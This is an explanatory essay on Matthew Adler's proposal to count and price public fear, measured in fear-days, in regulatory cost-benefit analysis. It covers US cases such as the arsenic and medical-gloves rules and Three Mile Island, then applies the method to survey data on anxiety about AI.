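# Matthew Adler's fear assessment and the cost of public anxiety about AI

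## Why Adler counts fear as a cost

Fear assessment is a proposed addition to the way governments evaluate regulation. An agency would predict how much fear a rule would cause or remove, value that fear in money, and count it alongside the deaths, illnesses and compliance costs it already counts. The legal scholar Matthew Adler introduced the term and worked out a method in *Fear Assessment* (2004). His proposal was aimed at US health and safety agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration. These agencies spend much of their time on things that frighten people, such as toxic waste, radiation and contaminated food, but they almost never treat the fear itself as a harm.

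### How regulators put prices on harm

Cost-benefit analysis compares policy options by putting a monetary value on their good and bad effects on people, and favours the option with the greatest net benefit. The results usually go into a regulatory impact assessment, a government's official account of a proposed rule's expected effects. Since 1981, US presidents have required agencies to prepare one for every major rule, roughly any rule with an economic effect of $100 million a year or more.

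Avoided deaths have no market price, as a water filter does, so economists turn to willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* explains the idea with an imaginary ballot. Suppose a public programme would lower people's risk of dying from some disease, and everyone who stands to benefit writes down the most they would pay for it. If the sums add up to more than the programme costs, the agency could in principle charge each person less than the programme is worth to them and still cover the bill. Economists call this a potential Pareto improvement, and it is the formal justification for cost-benefit analysis. The improvement is only potential because agencies hardly ever collect such charges, so some people may end up worse off.

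The amount each person would pay for a programme that reduces a risk of death depends on their finances, their attitude to risk, how much the programme reduces the danger, and how anxious they are about dying from that particular cause. The prices that agencies use for deaths may therefore already reflect a little of this fear, though nobody can tell how much.

Analysts use many small payments of this kind to derive the value of a statistical life, the sum used to price one expected death avoided. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $61 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of being killed. Together they would pay $6.1 million, and on average one of them would otherwise have died, so the value of a statistical life is $6.1 million. This figure is a rate of exchange between money and small risks. It doesn't measure what a named person's life is worth, and none of them has agreed to die for that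 amount. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the phrase in *The life you save may be your own* (1968). According to *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life* (Banzhaf, 2014), Schelling hoped to avoid the moral problems of valuing lives by talking about risks, but this only made those problems more complicated.

Health economists often use a different unit, the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. On this scale, a year in perfect health counts as 1 and death counts as 0. A person who spends ten years in a health state rated 0.9 loses one QALY, as does a person in perfect health who dies a year early.

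### The missing entry

Agencies leave some benefits of regulation uncounted, as the EPA did with its arsenic standard. The EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2001) limited arsenic in drinking water to 10 micrograms per litre. Congress's audit office, GAO (2001), reported compliance costs of about $180.4 million a year. Adler points out that, in counting the benefits, the EPA valued preventing a fatal cancer at $6.1 million and a nonfatal one at $607,000, but gave no figure for the peace of mind of people who would stop worrying about their tap water.

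At those prices, the rule's benefits would equal its costs if it prevented about 30 fatal cancers a year. Peace of mind could not lower that number, however many people were worried or how badly, because it had no dollar value in the calculation. The EPA noted that the rule had important health benefits that the agency could not quantify. Readers of the assessment could take those benefits into account, but they could not tell whether the benefits were worth a thousand dollars or a hundred million.

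The arsenic case was typical. Of 48 major US rules issued between 1996 and 1999, Adler found only one for which the agency had quantified or priced fear or a similar mental state. The Food and Drug Administration's rule on medical gloves is another rare case. This is puzzling because so much else gets a price. Environmental economists have put money values on the survival of species, clear views, wilderness, and the pleasure people take in hunting and fishing. Agencies price headaches, coughs and nausea, and it is hard to think of a principle that would justify counting these but not fear.

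### What fear is, and why it counts

Adler defines fear as a state in which a person believes that he or she may be harmed, wants not to be, is physically aroused (a racing heart, tense muscles), and feels distress. The belief and the desire alone are not fear. A driver who fastens a seat belt believes that a crash is possible and wants to avoid injury, but usually feels neither arousal nor distress. Eric Posner makes the same distinction in *Fear and the Regulatory Model of Counterterrorism* (2002). He writes that people can recognise a danger, judge its size and guard against it in a purely cognitive way, whereas fear narrows their attention to the threat and causes an unpleasant feeling that goes away only when they give in to the urge to flee.

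Anxiety involves the same arousal and distress as fear, but the anxious person senses that something may go wrong without a settled belief about what or when. A person with a phobia lacks the belief that they are in danger, or even believes the opposite. For example, someone terrified of a house spider may know that it is harmless. Distress matters most for Adler's purposes, and fear, anxiety and phobias all involve it.

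Adler argues that cost-benefit analysis exists to serve overall welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. Fear makes lives go worse, so an analysis that omits fear omits part of what it is supposed to measure.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Adler defends without choosing among the main philosophical theories of welfare. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, and fear feels bad. Preference theorists hold that a life goes well when people get what they want, and people generally want to avoid fear enough to spend money on it. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or desire them. Their lists differ, but any plausible list would probably include freedom from distress.

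Fear is a cost even when it is useful, as when it gets people out of a burning building, just as the pain of surgery is a cost even when the surgery helps. And if Posner is right that people can guard against a danger without being afraid of it, then some of the distress doesn't make them any safer. Many people would rather be frightened of a real threat than calm because nobody told them about it, which might lead a preference theorist to doubt that their fear is a cost. But people can value knowing the truth more than calm and still value calm.

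The conclusion is only prima facie, so it holds unless something outweighs it. The obvious candidate is "deliberation costs", Adler's term for the time, money and expertise that an analysis uses. An agency could accept the whole argument and still decide that measuring fear isn't worth the trouble for a small rule, or for one about a hazard that frightens few people. But an agency that accepts the argument can't leave fear out on the ground that it isn't a real harm.

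The first step can also be criticized on another ground, and Adler has since made some of that criticism himself. Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026), which introduces his recent book on fatality risks, reports his view that cost-benefit analysis can misvalue risk reductions for the poor and the elderly, because willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. For rules that save lives, Adler now prefers to score policies on a scale of individual well-being and give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. Fear still counts under this method, because a scale of well-being has to include distress, and it measures distress more directly than a price does. But the fear of someone whose life is already going badly would count for more than the same fear in someone comfortable.

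### Between the experts and the public

Adler was contributing to a debate about how far regulators should defer to public opinion on risk. In the late 1980s the EPA compared the public's ranking of environmental problems with its own experts' ranking. Toxic dumps, nuclear accidents, waste from nuclear plants, and factories that polluted rivers were among the health risks that worried the public most. The experts rated none of these "high" and did not rank two of them at all. The public ranked indoor radon and indoor air pollution last, though the experts rated both "high".

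Cass Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, describes two responses to that split. Technocrats want regulators to follow the scientific evidence and to educate the public where it is mistaken. Populists distrust the experts and think that in a democracy, people's fears should guide policy. The psychologist Paul Slovic, whose work Sunstein was reviewing, leans towards the populists. He argues that ordinary people have a "rival rationality" and that there is more to risk than the numbers. Sunstein interprets Slovic's experiments differently. Participants overestimated deaths from tornadoes, homicide and botulism, which make the news, and underestimated deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes, which rarely do. Sunstein concludes that policy should usually follow actual risk rather than perceived risk.

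Adler agrees with the technocrats on method but thinks they count too few harms. Suppose experts estimate that an old waste dump will cause 0.1 deaths among the 20,000 people who live near it, and cleaning it up would cost $10 million. A technocrat who counts only deaths and injuries values the clean-up at $610,000, a tenth of the value of a statistical life, and rejects it. A populist looks at how alarmed the residents are and may well approve it. Adler would keep the experts' $610,000 and add the value of the fear that the clean-up would remove. The project then passes only if removing that fear is worth at least $9.39 million, or about $470 per resident. Adler counts the fear once, as a loss in its own right, and does not let it change the estimate of deaths.

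Adler's separation of the two quantities had precedents. He credits Schelling's 1968 essay, Sunstein's work and, closest to his own proposal, Posner's article on terrorism. Writing after the attacks of September 11, Posner observed that cost-benefit analysis in theory counts anything people would pay to avoid as a harm, which plainly includes fear. He thought agencies ignored fear because reliable data on people's emotions are hard to get, and he said this was a practical excuse with no basis in the theory. He also saw that fear and danger need to be counted separately, because a visible but useless security measure might calm travellers without making them safer, while an effective measure that nobody notices would save lives without reducing fear.

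Posner cautioned, however, that people seem to get used to risks, as they have to the risk of dying in a car, and that a fear that will fade by itself may not justify a costly permanent rule. This is a fair point, but it only affects how much fear to count. If the dread lasts two years, an analyst can count two years of it.

### Three Mile Island

The U.S. Supreme Court had already settled this question in a way that may have kept agencies from considering fear for decades. On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. It turned out to have released no dangerous radiation, but the governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave, and many residents stayed away for days. The other reactor, Unit 1, was already shut down for refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered its owner, Metropolitan Edison, to keep it shut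 until the commission could decide whether it was safe to run.

A residents' group, People Against Nuclear Energy, argued to the commission that restarting Unit 1 would cause severe psychological harm to people living nearby and damage the stability and cohesion of their communities. The commission declined to take evidence on these harms. The residents sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major actions, and won in the court of appeals. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983).

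All the parties agreed that the act covers effects on health, which can include psychological health. The Court's first reason for refusing was that the act covers only effects with a reasonably close causal link to a change in the physical environment. A risk of an accident is not such a change, because a risk is by definition something that has not happened. The risk and the residents' perception of it came between the restart and their distress, and Justice Rehnquist wrote for the Court that "the element of risk lengthens the causal chain beyond the reach of NEPA." Otherwise, he suggested, the commission might have to study the anxiety of residents' relatives in other states. Justice Brennan, concurring, stressed that psychological injury does count when it comes from the direct sensory impact of a physical change.

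The second reason was practical. Agencies would have to spend heavily on psychiatric expertise they had no other use for, leaving less for protecting the environment. They would also find it very hard to tell real psychological harm from mere opposition to a policy.

Neither reason counts against Adler's argument that fear is a loss of welfare. The first depends on the wording and purpose of one statute about the physical environment, and cost-benefit analysis is not limited to the physical environment. The Court accepted that risk can cause stress serious enough to damage health, and it left Congress free to order agencies to look into it. The second reason is an objection to the time and money agencies would spend on deliberation, and its force depends on how much of each they need to measure fear. The justices also ruled only on what agencies must do and did not forbid any agency to measure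 fear.

Adler conjectures that the decision discouraged agencies from trying anyway. This is plausible, because an agency lawyer who has read the opinion has little reason to recommend a study that no court will demand. But Posner's simpler explanation, that the data are hard to get, would account for the one rule in 48 equally well.

Unit 1 did eventually run again, and it shut down in September 2019, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania. Five years later its present owner, Constellation Energy, agreed to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years. The electricity is meant for AI data centres. Hall (2026) reports in *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* that the reactor is on track to start generating by the middle of 2027. Some of the neighbours are worried again, and the 1983 ruling still allows the commission to finish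 its environmental review without measuring how worried they are.

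## How fear would be measured and priced

To value a cut in air pollution, agencies predict how many days of headache, coughing or nausea it would prevent, and multiply each total by a standard price per day. Adler proposes measuring and pricing fear the same way. His unit is the fear-day, a day on which a person is substantially more fearful or anxious than the population norm.

### Counting fear-days

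The analyst starts with individuals. For each option, including the option of doing nothing, the analyst estimates the chance that each affected person will be fearful on each day. The sum of those chances over all people and all days is the expected number of fear-days:

F(option) = Σᵢ Σₜ pᵢₜ(option)

Here pᵢₜ is the chance that person i is fearful on day t. The value of the option is the difference from the baseline multiplied by a standard price v:

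Value = v × [F(baseline) − F(option)]

Suppose 20,000 people live near a hazard, and over the next 100 days each has a 10% chance of being fearful on any given day. That makes 200,000 expected fear-days. If removing the hazard would cut the chance to 5%, it would prevent 100,000 of them. At Adler's illustrative price of $50 per fear-day, the benefit is $5 million. The same formula gives a negative value to a measure that frightens people, such as an alarming warning label.

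The unit is crude because it counts a day of panic the same as a day just above the threshold and leaves out mild unease. An agency could define several grades of fear and price each one, but that would take more surveys and expert time.

The probabilities are the hardest part to estimate. The analyst needs to know how people's state of mind changes when the hazard changes. Asking people whether a hazard worries them isn't enough, because someone can be "very worried" about nuclear waste and think about it only twice a year. Dustmann and Fasani (2016) measured this kind of change for crime in England and Wales. They followed the same people over several years and compared their mental health with local crime rates, accounting for people moving house. Crime caused residents considerable distress, mainly depression and anxiety, and property crime caused most of it. Estimates of such harm to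 non-victims are scarce, but the study shows that they are possible.

### Why fear has its own price

Adler prefers unbundled valuation, which prices the fear of a harm separately from the risk of the harm. Using a higher value of a statistical life for deaths that people dread would be simpler, but his main reason for separating the two is that fear does not rise in proportion to probability.

Sunstein cites an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical answer was $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. If payments had risen in proportion to the probability, people who offered $7 to avoid the 1% chance would have offered $693 to avoid the 99% chance. Probability mattered far more when the threat was losing $20, with typical answers of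 $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. Sunstein calls the weak response to probability in the shock case "probability neglect". People who picture a frightening outcome react to the picture and give little thought to how likely it is.

The experiment measured hypothetical payments, so it is only indirect evidence about fear. But if fear behaves the same way, a rule that halves a risk will halve the expected deaths and may hardly reduce the fear. Removing the last small part of a risk could calm many people while saving almost nobody. Fear also depends on how large people think a risk is, rather than on experts' estimates.

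Adler illustrates the problem with a toxin whose removal might avoid either 10 or 20 deaths and either 1 million or 25 million fear-days. An agency that used a higher price for dreaded deaths would have to choose one premium per death for all four combinations, even though the right premium, at $50 a fear-day, would vary fiftyfold among them.

| Deaths avoided | Fear-days avoided | Value of the fear avoided | Premium needed per death |
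|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | $50 million | $5 million |
| 10 | 25 million | $1.25 billion | $125 million |
| 20 | 1 million | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| 20 | 25 million | $1.25 billion | $62.5 million |

A premium per death avoided fails for a security measure that, like Posner's example, calms travellers without saving lives, because the premium comes to zero when no deaths are avoided. Sunstein thought it entirely possible that the airport security measures introduced after September 11 saved nobody, and that they might cause hundreds of deaths by leading travellers to drive instead of fly. If a measure causes more deaths than it prevents, the premium counts against it, even if it removes a great deal of fear.

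Pricing fear separately also limits the influence of panic. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that people can overreact to risks that provoke strong emotions, and that governments need ways to dampen public demands as well as overcome inaction. Under unbundled valuation, a public outcry increases the estimated benefits only by the monetary value of the fear itself.

Adding the two prices is an approximation that works best when both changes are small for each person. Someone who would pay $600 to remove a danger and $600 to remove the fear of it may not have $1,200 to pay for both. The sum also becomes unreliable when the risk of death is large, because the number of days a person might spend in fear then depends on whether they survive. Adding the prices also double-counts any dread already included in the price of a death. Economists often derive that price from the extra wages people demand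 for dangerous jobs, part of which may compensate them for being afraid at work.

### Asking people for a price

The same difficulty is one reason Adler would not take the price of a fear-day from market behaviour. Houses near a waste dump may sell for less because buyers think the dump is dangerous, because it smells, or because they would lie awake worrying about it. The discount combines all three, and it depends on buyers' beliefs about the risk, which may be wrong. He prefers contingent valuation, a survey method. An interviewer can describe a day of anxiety, tell respondents that their actual safety will not change, and ask what they would pay to avoid that day. The obvious weakness is that respondents don't actually have to pay.

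Adler wants respondents to be calm. A frightened person concentrates on the threat and may offer almost anything to make the fear stop, so the offer is a poor guide to how much the fear matters in the person's life as a whole. But calm people can forget how bad fear is. Interviewers could reduce this problem by choosing people who were recently frightened and have since recovered.

Even a calm answer can be mistaken. Someone might offer $200 to avoid a day of anxiety in the false belief that it would permanently damage their heart. Their willingness to pay is $200, but the day would not set them back by that much. Adler therefore replaces willingness to pay with a welfare equivalent, the sum that would truly offset the change in the person's well-being, judged calmly and with good information. If W is well-being and y is income, the welfare equivalent of a day of fear is the sum m for which

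W(y − m, without the fear) = W(y, with the fear)

An agency can't observe m directly. It can estimate m by carefully interviewing a calm, well-informed person, and can correct the answer if it has reason to think the person was mistaken.

The interviewer also has to make clear which costs the price should cover. Fear has an intrinsic cost, which is that it feels bad. It can also keep people from working, damage their health and strain their relationships. The intrinsic cost of a fear-day should be much the same whatever the person is afraid of, so one standard price can cover it. The other effects vary more. A sales representative who fears flying may lose a job, while someone who never travels may have the same fear with none of these effects. If respondents include lost pay in their answers, an agency that adds lost output separately will count the same loss twice.

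### The price in the gloves rule

Agencies that don't want to commission a survey can work from QALYs instead. FDA economists did this in 2003, when the agency proposed stricter leak standards for medical gloves. Health workers who notice a torn glove sometimes have a blood test for HIV or hepatitis. Most of the tests are negative, but people worry while they wait for the result. Fewer faulty gloves would mean fewer tests and less worry.

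The economists started with $5 million for a statistical death. They spread that sum over the remaining healthy years of a typical 35-year-old man, which gave $373,000 per QALY at a discount rate of 7%. They then needed to know how much of a healthy day the worry takes away. One health scale put the loss from depression, crying and poor concentration at up to 8%. Research on stressful events suggested that concern about one's health contributes about a sixth of what it takes to set off a major stressful episode. A sixth of 8% is about 1.3%, and the economists assumed that results arrive within a day:

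$373,000 ÷ 365 × 0.013 ≈ $13 per test

Adler quotes this calculation from the proposed rule. The FDA's final rule, *Medical Devices; Patient Examination and Surgeons' Gloves; Test Procedures and Acceptance Criteria* (2006), kept the anxiety value and added a second estimate of $8 per test, using a 3% discount rate. The FDA expected the rule to prevent about 120,000 unnecessary tests in its first year, so it valued the relief from anxiety at between $1 million and $1.6 million. Over ten years, the rule's total benefits averaged about $15 million a year and its costs $6.6 million, so the benefits would have easily exceeded the costs without the anxiety value.

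The rule shows that pricing anxiety can take little work, since the economists relied on published research and a few lines of arithmetic. But the figure is weak, because it treats a sixth of the stress needed to set off a major episode as a sixth of the distress felt during one. The price also rises by more than half when the discount rate goes from 3% to 7%, which is odd for anxiety that lasts one day. This happens because the economists derived the value of a day from the value of a whole life, and a higher discount rate raises the value of each year of that life.

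The result depends most on how bad the agency thinks a day of fear is. Adler also considers a much larger loss, 0.257 of a day in perfect health. With QALYs priced at roughly $70,000 to $175,000, a day of fear then costs between $49 and $123. At the $373,000 per QALY used for gloves, it costs $262, twenty times the FDA's figure, solely because the assumed severity is higher.

Adler doubts the higher figures. When researchers ask people what they would pay to avoid a day of minor illness, the answers are much lower, such as $25 for a day of headache. A fear-day could well be worse than that, but it is hard to believe that a day of ordinary worry is ten times worse. The QALY calculation also assumes that people trade money for a day's discomfort at the same rate as for small risks of death, and there is little reason to expect that. A loss of 0.257 would mean that four days of fear are about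 as bad as losing a whole day of healthy life. Some terrified people might agree, but most people who are anxious about their tap water probably would not. The FDA's $13 looks low, since it would make a day of waiting for an HIV result only about half as bad as a day of headache.

The price set on a fear-day can decide whether a project passes. The waste-dump clean-up in the earlier example needed $9.39 million of relief from fear to justify its cost. At $262 a fear-day, it would have to spare each of the 20,000 residents just under two days of fear. At $50 the requirement rises to more than nine days each, and at $13 to about 36.

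### British prices for crime and well-being

In *Estimating the Economic and Social Costs of the Fear of Crime*, the British researchers Dolan and Peasgood (2007) divided the cost of anticipating crime into health losses and other losses. The other losses arise when people change their behaviour, for instance by paying for taxis at night, or come to think worse of their society. Dolan and Peasgood put a provisional money value on the health losses, but they had no data for the intangible cost of changed behaviour, such as the evenings out that people give up.

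Dolan and Peasgood also warned that these costs are unstable. Fear of crime can rise or fall with press coverage, political campaigns and the behaviour of the police and neighbours, even if the risk of becoming a victim stays the same. This is a serious problem for fear assessment because its baseline is a forecast. An analyst who surveys a town during a newspaper campaign about burglary may predict that fear will last for years when it would have faded in a month.

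Spending is easier to price than distress. The Home Office's *The economic and social costs of crime*, which covers 2015/16, estimates what people spend on defending themselves against crime and what it costs to administer insurance. This spending is part of the cost of anticipating crime, but it is a poor measure of fear, because a household that buys a good lock may stop worrying while one that can't afford a lock may stay frightened.

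The UK Treasury has gone further and priced well-being in general. *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (MacLennan, Stead and Little, 2021) helps officials assess how policies affect people's well-being. HM Treasury's accompanying *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper* recommends a central value of £13,000 for a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, lasting a year. The bottom of the range is meant to be as consistent as possible with the Treasury's existing price for a QALY, and the top comes from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction.

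If fear lowered someone's life satisfaction by a full point, the central value would put its cost at about £36 a day, which is closer to the surveyed price of a headache than to $262. But the survey question is about people's lives as a whole, so it will probably detect years of dread better than one bad afternoon. The answers also reflect fear's effects on a person's work, health and relationships. The £36 therefore covers more than the intrinsic cost of fear, and an agency that added those effects separately would count them twice.

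The Treasury still supports the approach. It updated its main appraisal manual, *The Green Book (2026)*, in February 2026. When an MP asked that June whether the well-being guidance would be revised, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, replied that the new edition "reaffirms the importance of considering wellbeing" (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

Sunstein, who had overseen US regulation in the Obama administration, was more doubtful in 2016. He thought that surveys of well-being provide valuable information, but that analysts could not yet translate the consequences of a regulation into points on a well-being scale, and so could not use the scales to value regulations. An agency needs to estimate how many points a rule will add before it can apply a price per point. Dustmann and Fasani's work on crime suggests that analysts can sometimes make such estimates, but they could compare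 places because crime rates differ from place to place and change at different times. A national rule that takes effect everywhere on the same day doesn't allow that comparison.

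## What an assessment of AI anxiety would contain

An agency that wanted to price anxiety about AI would need to know how many people AI makes fearful on a typical day, and how many would still be fearful under the proposed rule. Nobody appears to have published an application of Adler's method to AI, so the sums in this section are illustrations. Pollsters have surveyed Americans extensively about AI, but mostly about their opinions, which are hard to convert into fear-days.

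### What the surveys measure

In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. More concerned than excited was the answer of 52%, up from 50% a year earlier, while 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% were equally both. The question doesn't measure how strong either feeling is. Someone with a slight reservation about chatbots and no enthusiasm for them gives the same answer as someone who lies awake worrying. In the AP-NORC poll covered by Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but people can think that without feeling anxious.

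YouGov (2026) came closer to measuring fear. In a survey that ended on April 2, it asked 1,099 US adult citizens to pick from a list all the words that described how they felt about advances in AI. While 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned", only 23% chose "scared" and 14% "overwhelmed". An analyst who counted every "concerned" respondent as frightened would therefore get about twice as many people as chose "scared".

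Even the 23% can't be converted into fear-days, because YouGov did not ask how often people felt scared. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so 23% is about 62 million people. At Adler's illustrative $50 per fear-day, the annual cost is $3.1 billion if each of them has one fear-day a year because of AI, and $37 billion if each has one a month.

Many people also worry more about the country than about themselves. In the same survey, 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society and 28% expected them in their own lives. Similarly, 64% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States, while among employed people, 41% expected fewer jobs in their own industry, 36% were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay, and 14% were very concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of adults expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose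 from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, but this is a forecast about the economy, which retired people can make without fearing for themselves.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 29% of 1,330 US adults surveyed in February and March were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, and 10% were very worried. Another 30% were not working. The share who were worried was 44% among people aged 30 to 49 and 8% among those over 65, most of whom were not working.

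Under Adler's definition, people feel fear only if they believe they may be harmed themselves. This excludes a father who dreads what AI will do to his daughter's career. His distress feels just as bad, and an analysis based on welfare should probably count it. But the analyst would need evidence of his distress, and his pessimism about the job market isn't enough.

### Worry about extinction

Survey results about human extinction depend heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The poll had 1,202 respondents, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026).

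In March, YouGov had asked about the possibility that any technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth. Only 41% were concerned and 14% very concerned. AI is a technology, so people worried about extinction from AI should also worry about extinction from technology, and YouGov's figure should be at least as high as Quinnipiac's. Part of the gap may be because Quinnipiac's poll came six months later, after prominent warnings about rogue AI agents. But Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten", is also much easier to agree with than YouGov's "will cause the end".

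Fear of AI now also varies with political identity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Conservatives had presumably heard much of the same news about AI, so an agency can't assume that fear will follow the experts' estimate of the risk.

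The strongest evidence against inferring dread from belief comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an online magazine. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. The voters who thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high made up 25% of the sample, or more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. A person can be terrified of something and still vote on the price of food, especially if they doubt that politicians can reduce the danger. Still, it is hard to believe that a quarter of American voters spend much of the year in mortal fear of AI and rank it below two other issues.

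### Measuring anxiety directly

Psychologists have built questionnaires specifically for AI anxiety. The best known may be the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which has 21 items, each answered on a seven-point scale. The items cover anxiety about learning to use AI, about humanlike machines, about losing jobs to AI, and about misuse and loss of control.

Sivenas (2025), in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, gave the items on learning and jobs to 109 sixteen-year-olds at three Greek high schools who had spent eight hours using the chatbot in class. The students were moderately anxious about learning AI and more anxious about jobs. Their attitudes to AI had essentially no correlation with their anxiety. If that held for adults, we could infer almost nothing about someone's anxiety from their disapproval of AI. The sample is small and young, and the students were answering mostly about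 learning to use a tool, so the result is only a reason to be cautious about estimating fear from opinions.

After seeing the chatbot invent answers, many of the students also reported using it only for subjects they knew well enough to check. That looks like sensible caution, which needn't involve distress. The difference between caution and distress matters if an agency wants to add the further costs of fear, such as a degree abandoned or a job turned down because someone expects AI to take it over. The surveys above show that people worry about their jobs, but not whether the worry changes what they study, where they work or how much they save. Until someone measures those effects, an agency would do better to put a monetary value only on the distress and describe the other effects in words.

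A usable survey would measure worry about AI the way health researchers measure headaches, by asking on how many of the past seven days it had distressed the respondent, how badly, and for how long. It would also include a general measure of anxiety, because some people are anxious most of the time and would worry about something else if not AI. Annenberg already has a suitable panel. It interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and the correlation between their answers on AI's likely impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The average hardly moved, but many individuals changed their minds, so a single interview is a poor basis for predicting someone's anxiety over several years.

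Adler counts fear-days against the population norm, so his unit needs one adjustment for a hazard as widespread as AI. If AI made nearly everyone a little more anxious, the norm would rise and the count of fear-days might not change. An agency could avoid this by holding the norm at its level in an earlier year.

### What governments have counted

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) estimated the costs and benefits of three options for regulating AI over ten years. The preferred option, which would have required existing regulators to have regard to a set of AI principles, had costs of £387 million and benefits of £35.9 million. The strictest, with a central AI regulator and mandatory requirements, had costs of about £7.6 billion and benefits of £56.7 million.

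Officials put a monetary value only on benefits from extra sales. They reasoned that regulation would increase public trust in AI, and that people who trusted it more would buy more of it. They also expected consumers to gain from a reduction in harm, but put no figure on that. Their total therefore included relief from anxiety only where it led to a purchase, and it counted purchases prompted by regulation even if the buyers were still worried.

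The department listed "damage to physical and mental health" among the risks of AI. This could cover harm done by an AI system, such as a chatbot giving a depressed teenager dangerous advice. Fear of AI is a different harm, and it can affect people who have never used a chatbot. The department also proposed to track the proportion of the public who are positive about AI, but approval is no better a measure of distress than the American polls are.

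In the United States, the question of what to count arises only for some AI measures. The presidential requirement for cost-benefit analysis covers major rules written by federal agencies, but not acts of Congress, executive orders or voluntary agreements with AI companies, however large their effects. Much federal action on AI has taken these three forms. California has a comparable requirement for state regulations with an economic impact of more than $50 million.

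Federal agencies follow a White House manual called Circular A-4. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to reinstate it. The 2003 manual tells agencies to put a dollar value on effects where they can, quantify those they can't price, and describe the rest. If an unpriced effect is likely to be important, the agency should calculate how large it would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs. An agency could do this calculation for public fear without first determining how frightened people are.

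### Whether the measurement is worth its cost

Fear assessment has deliberation costs, so Adler doesn't recommend it for every rule. He gives six factors for an agency to consider: whether the other benefits already settle the matter, how many people the hazard affects, how fearful those people are, how much dread the hazard arouses, how salient it is to the public, and whether it might be causally inert. A hazard is causally inert if total fear would stay the same without it.

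The other benefits rarely settle the matter for AI, because agencies can seldom put a monetary value on them. Gibson and Tang, of Harvard Kennedy School, argue that standard cost-benefit methods are hard to apply to AI regulation when costs and benefits are very uncertain and the possible harm is "near-existential". In the British figures, every option had a net cost when only the monetized effects were counted, and the government still preferred one with a net cost of £351 million. It must have based that choice on the benefits it hadn't monetized, which could include relief from fear.

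The strongest argument for measuring AI anxiety is the number of people it could affect. The waste dump Adler discusses frightened at most 20,000 residents. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that by the summer of 2026 only 5% of American adults had heard nothing about AI, so almost the whole adult population could be anxious about it.

How fearful the affected people are depends on the rule. A rule on AI in hiring would affect many of the people aged 30 to 49 who worry most about their jobs, while a rule on labelling computer-generated music would probably calm very few people. How dreadful the hazard is also depends on the rule. Few hazards could be more dreadful than human extinction, but most AI rules deal with more ordinary harms, such as unfair credit scores or leaked personal data, which may cause more anger than fear.

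Three-quarters of adults had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but very few voters treat it as a leading political issue. Awareness is probably the more relevant measure of salience for Adler's purposes, since people must know about a hazard to fear it but can fear it without voting on it.

These five factors justify a modest effort, but not a large study for each minor regulation. Adding a few questions to an existing survey panel would cost very little compared with a $100 million rule, and the answers could be used for many later rules too. The case would still fail if regulation had no effect on how anxious people are, because it would then avoid no fear-days.

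### A break-even sum

Suppose a rule on AI costs $100 million a year and its only priced benefit is reducing fear. At $50 per fear-day, it breaks even if it prevents 2 million fear-days a year, equivalent to one day for one in every 135 American adults. A higher price per fear-day lowers the number it must prevent. The lowest price below comes from the FDA's glove calculation, and the highest comes from the severe version of the QALY method.

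| Price of a fear-day | Fear-days the rule must prevent each year | Adults who must be spared one day |
|---|---|---|
| $13 | 7.7 million | 1 in 35 |
| $50 | 2 million | 1 in 135 |
| $262 | 382,000 | 1 in 700 |

A similar test applies to the British options. At £36 a fear-day, the figure based on the Treasury's well-being value, the preferred option would need to prevent about 10 million fear-days over ten years to make up its £351 million shortfall. That is one day for roughly one in every five or six adults. The strictest option, with a shortfall of £7.5 billion, would need to prevent only about four fear-days per adult over the decade. Discounting would raise both numbers somewhat.

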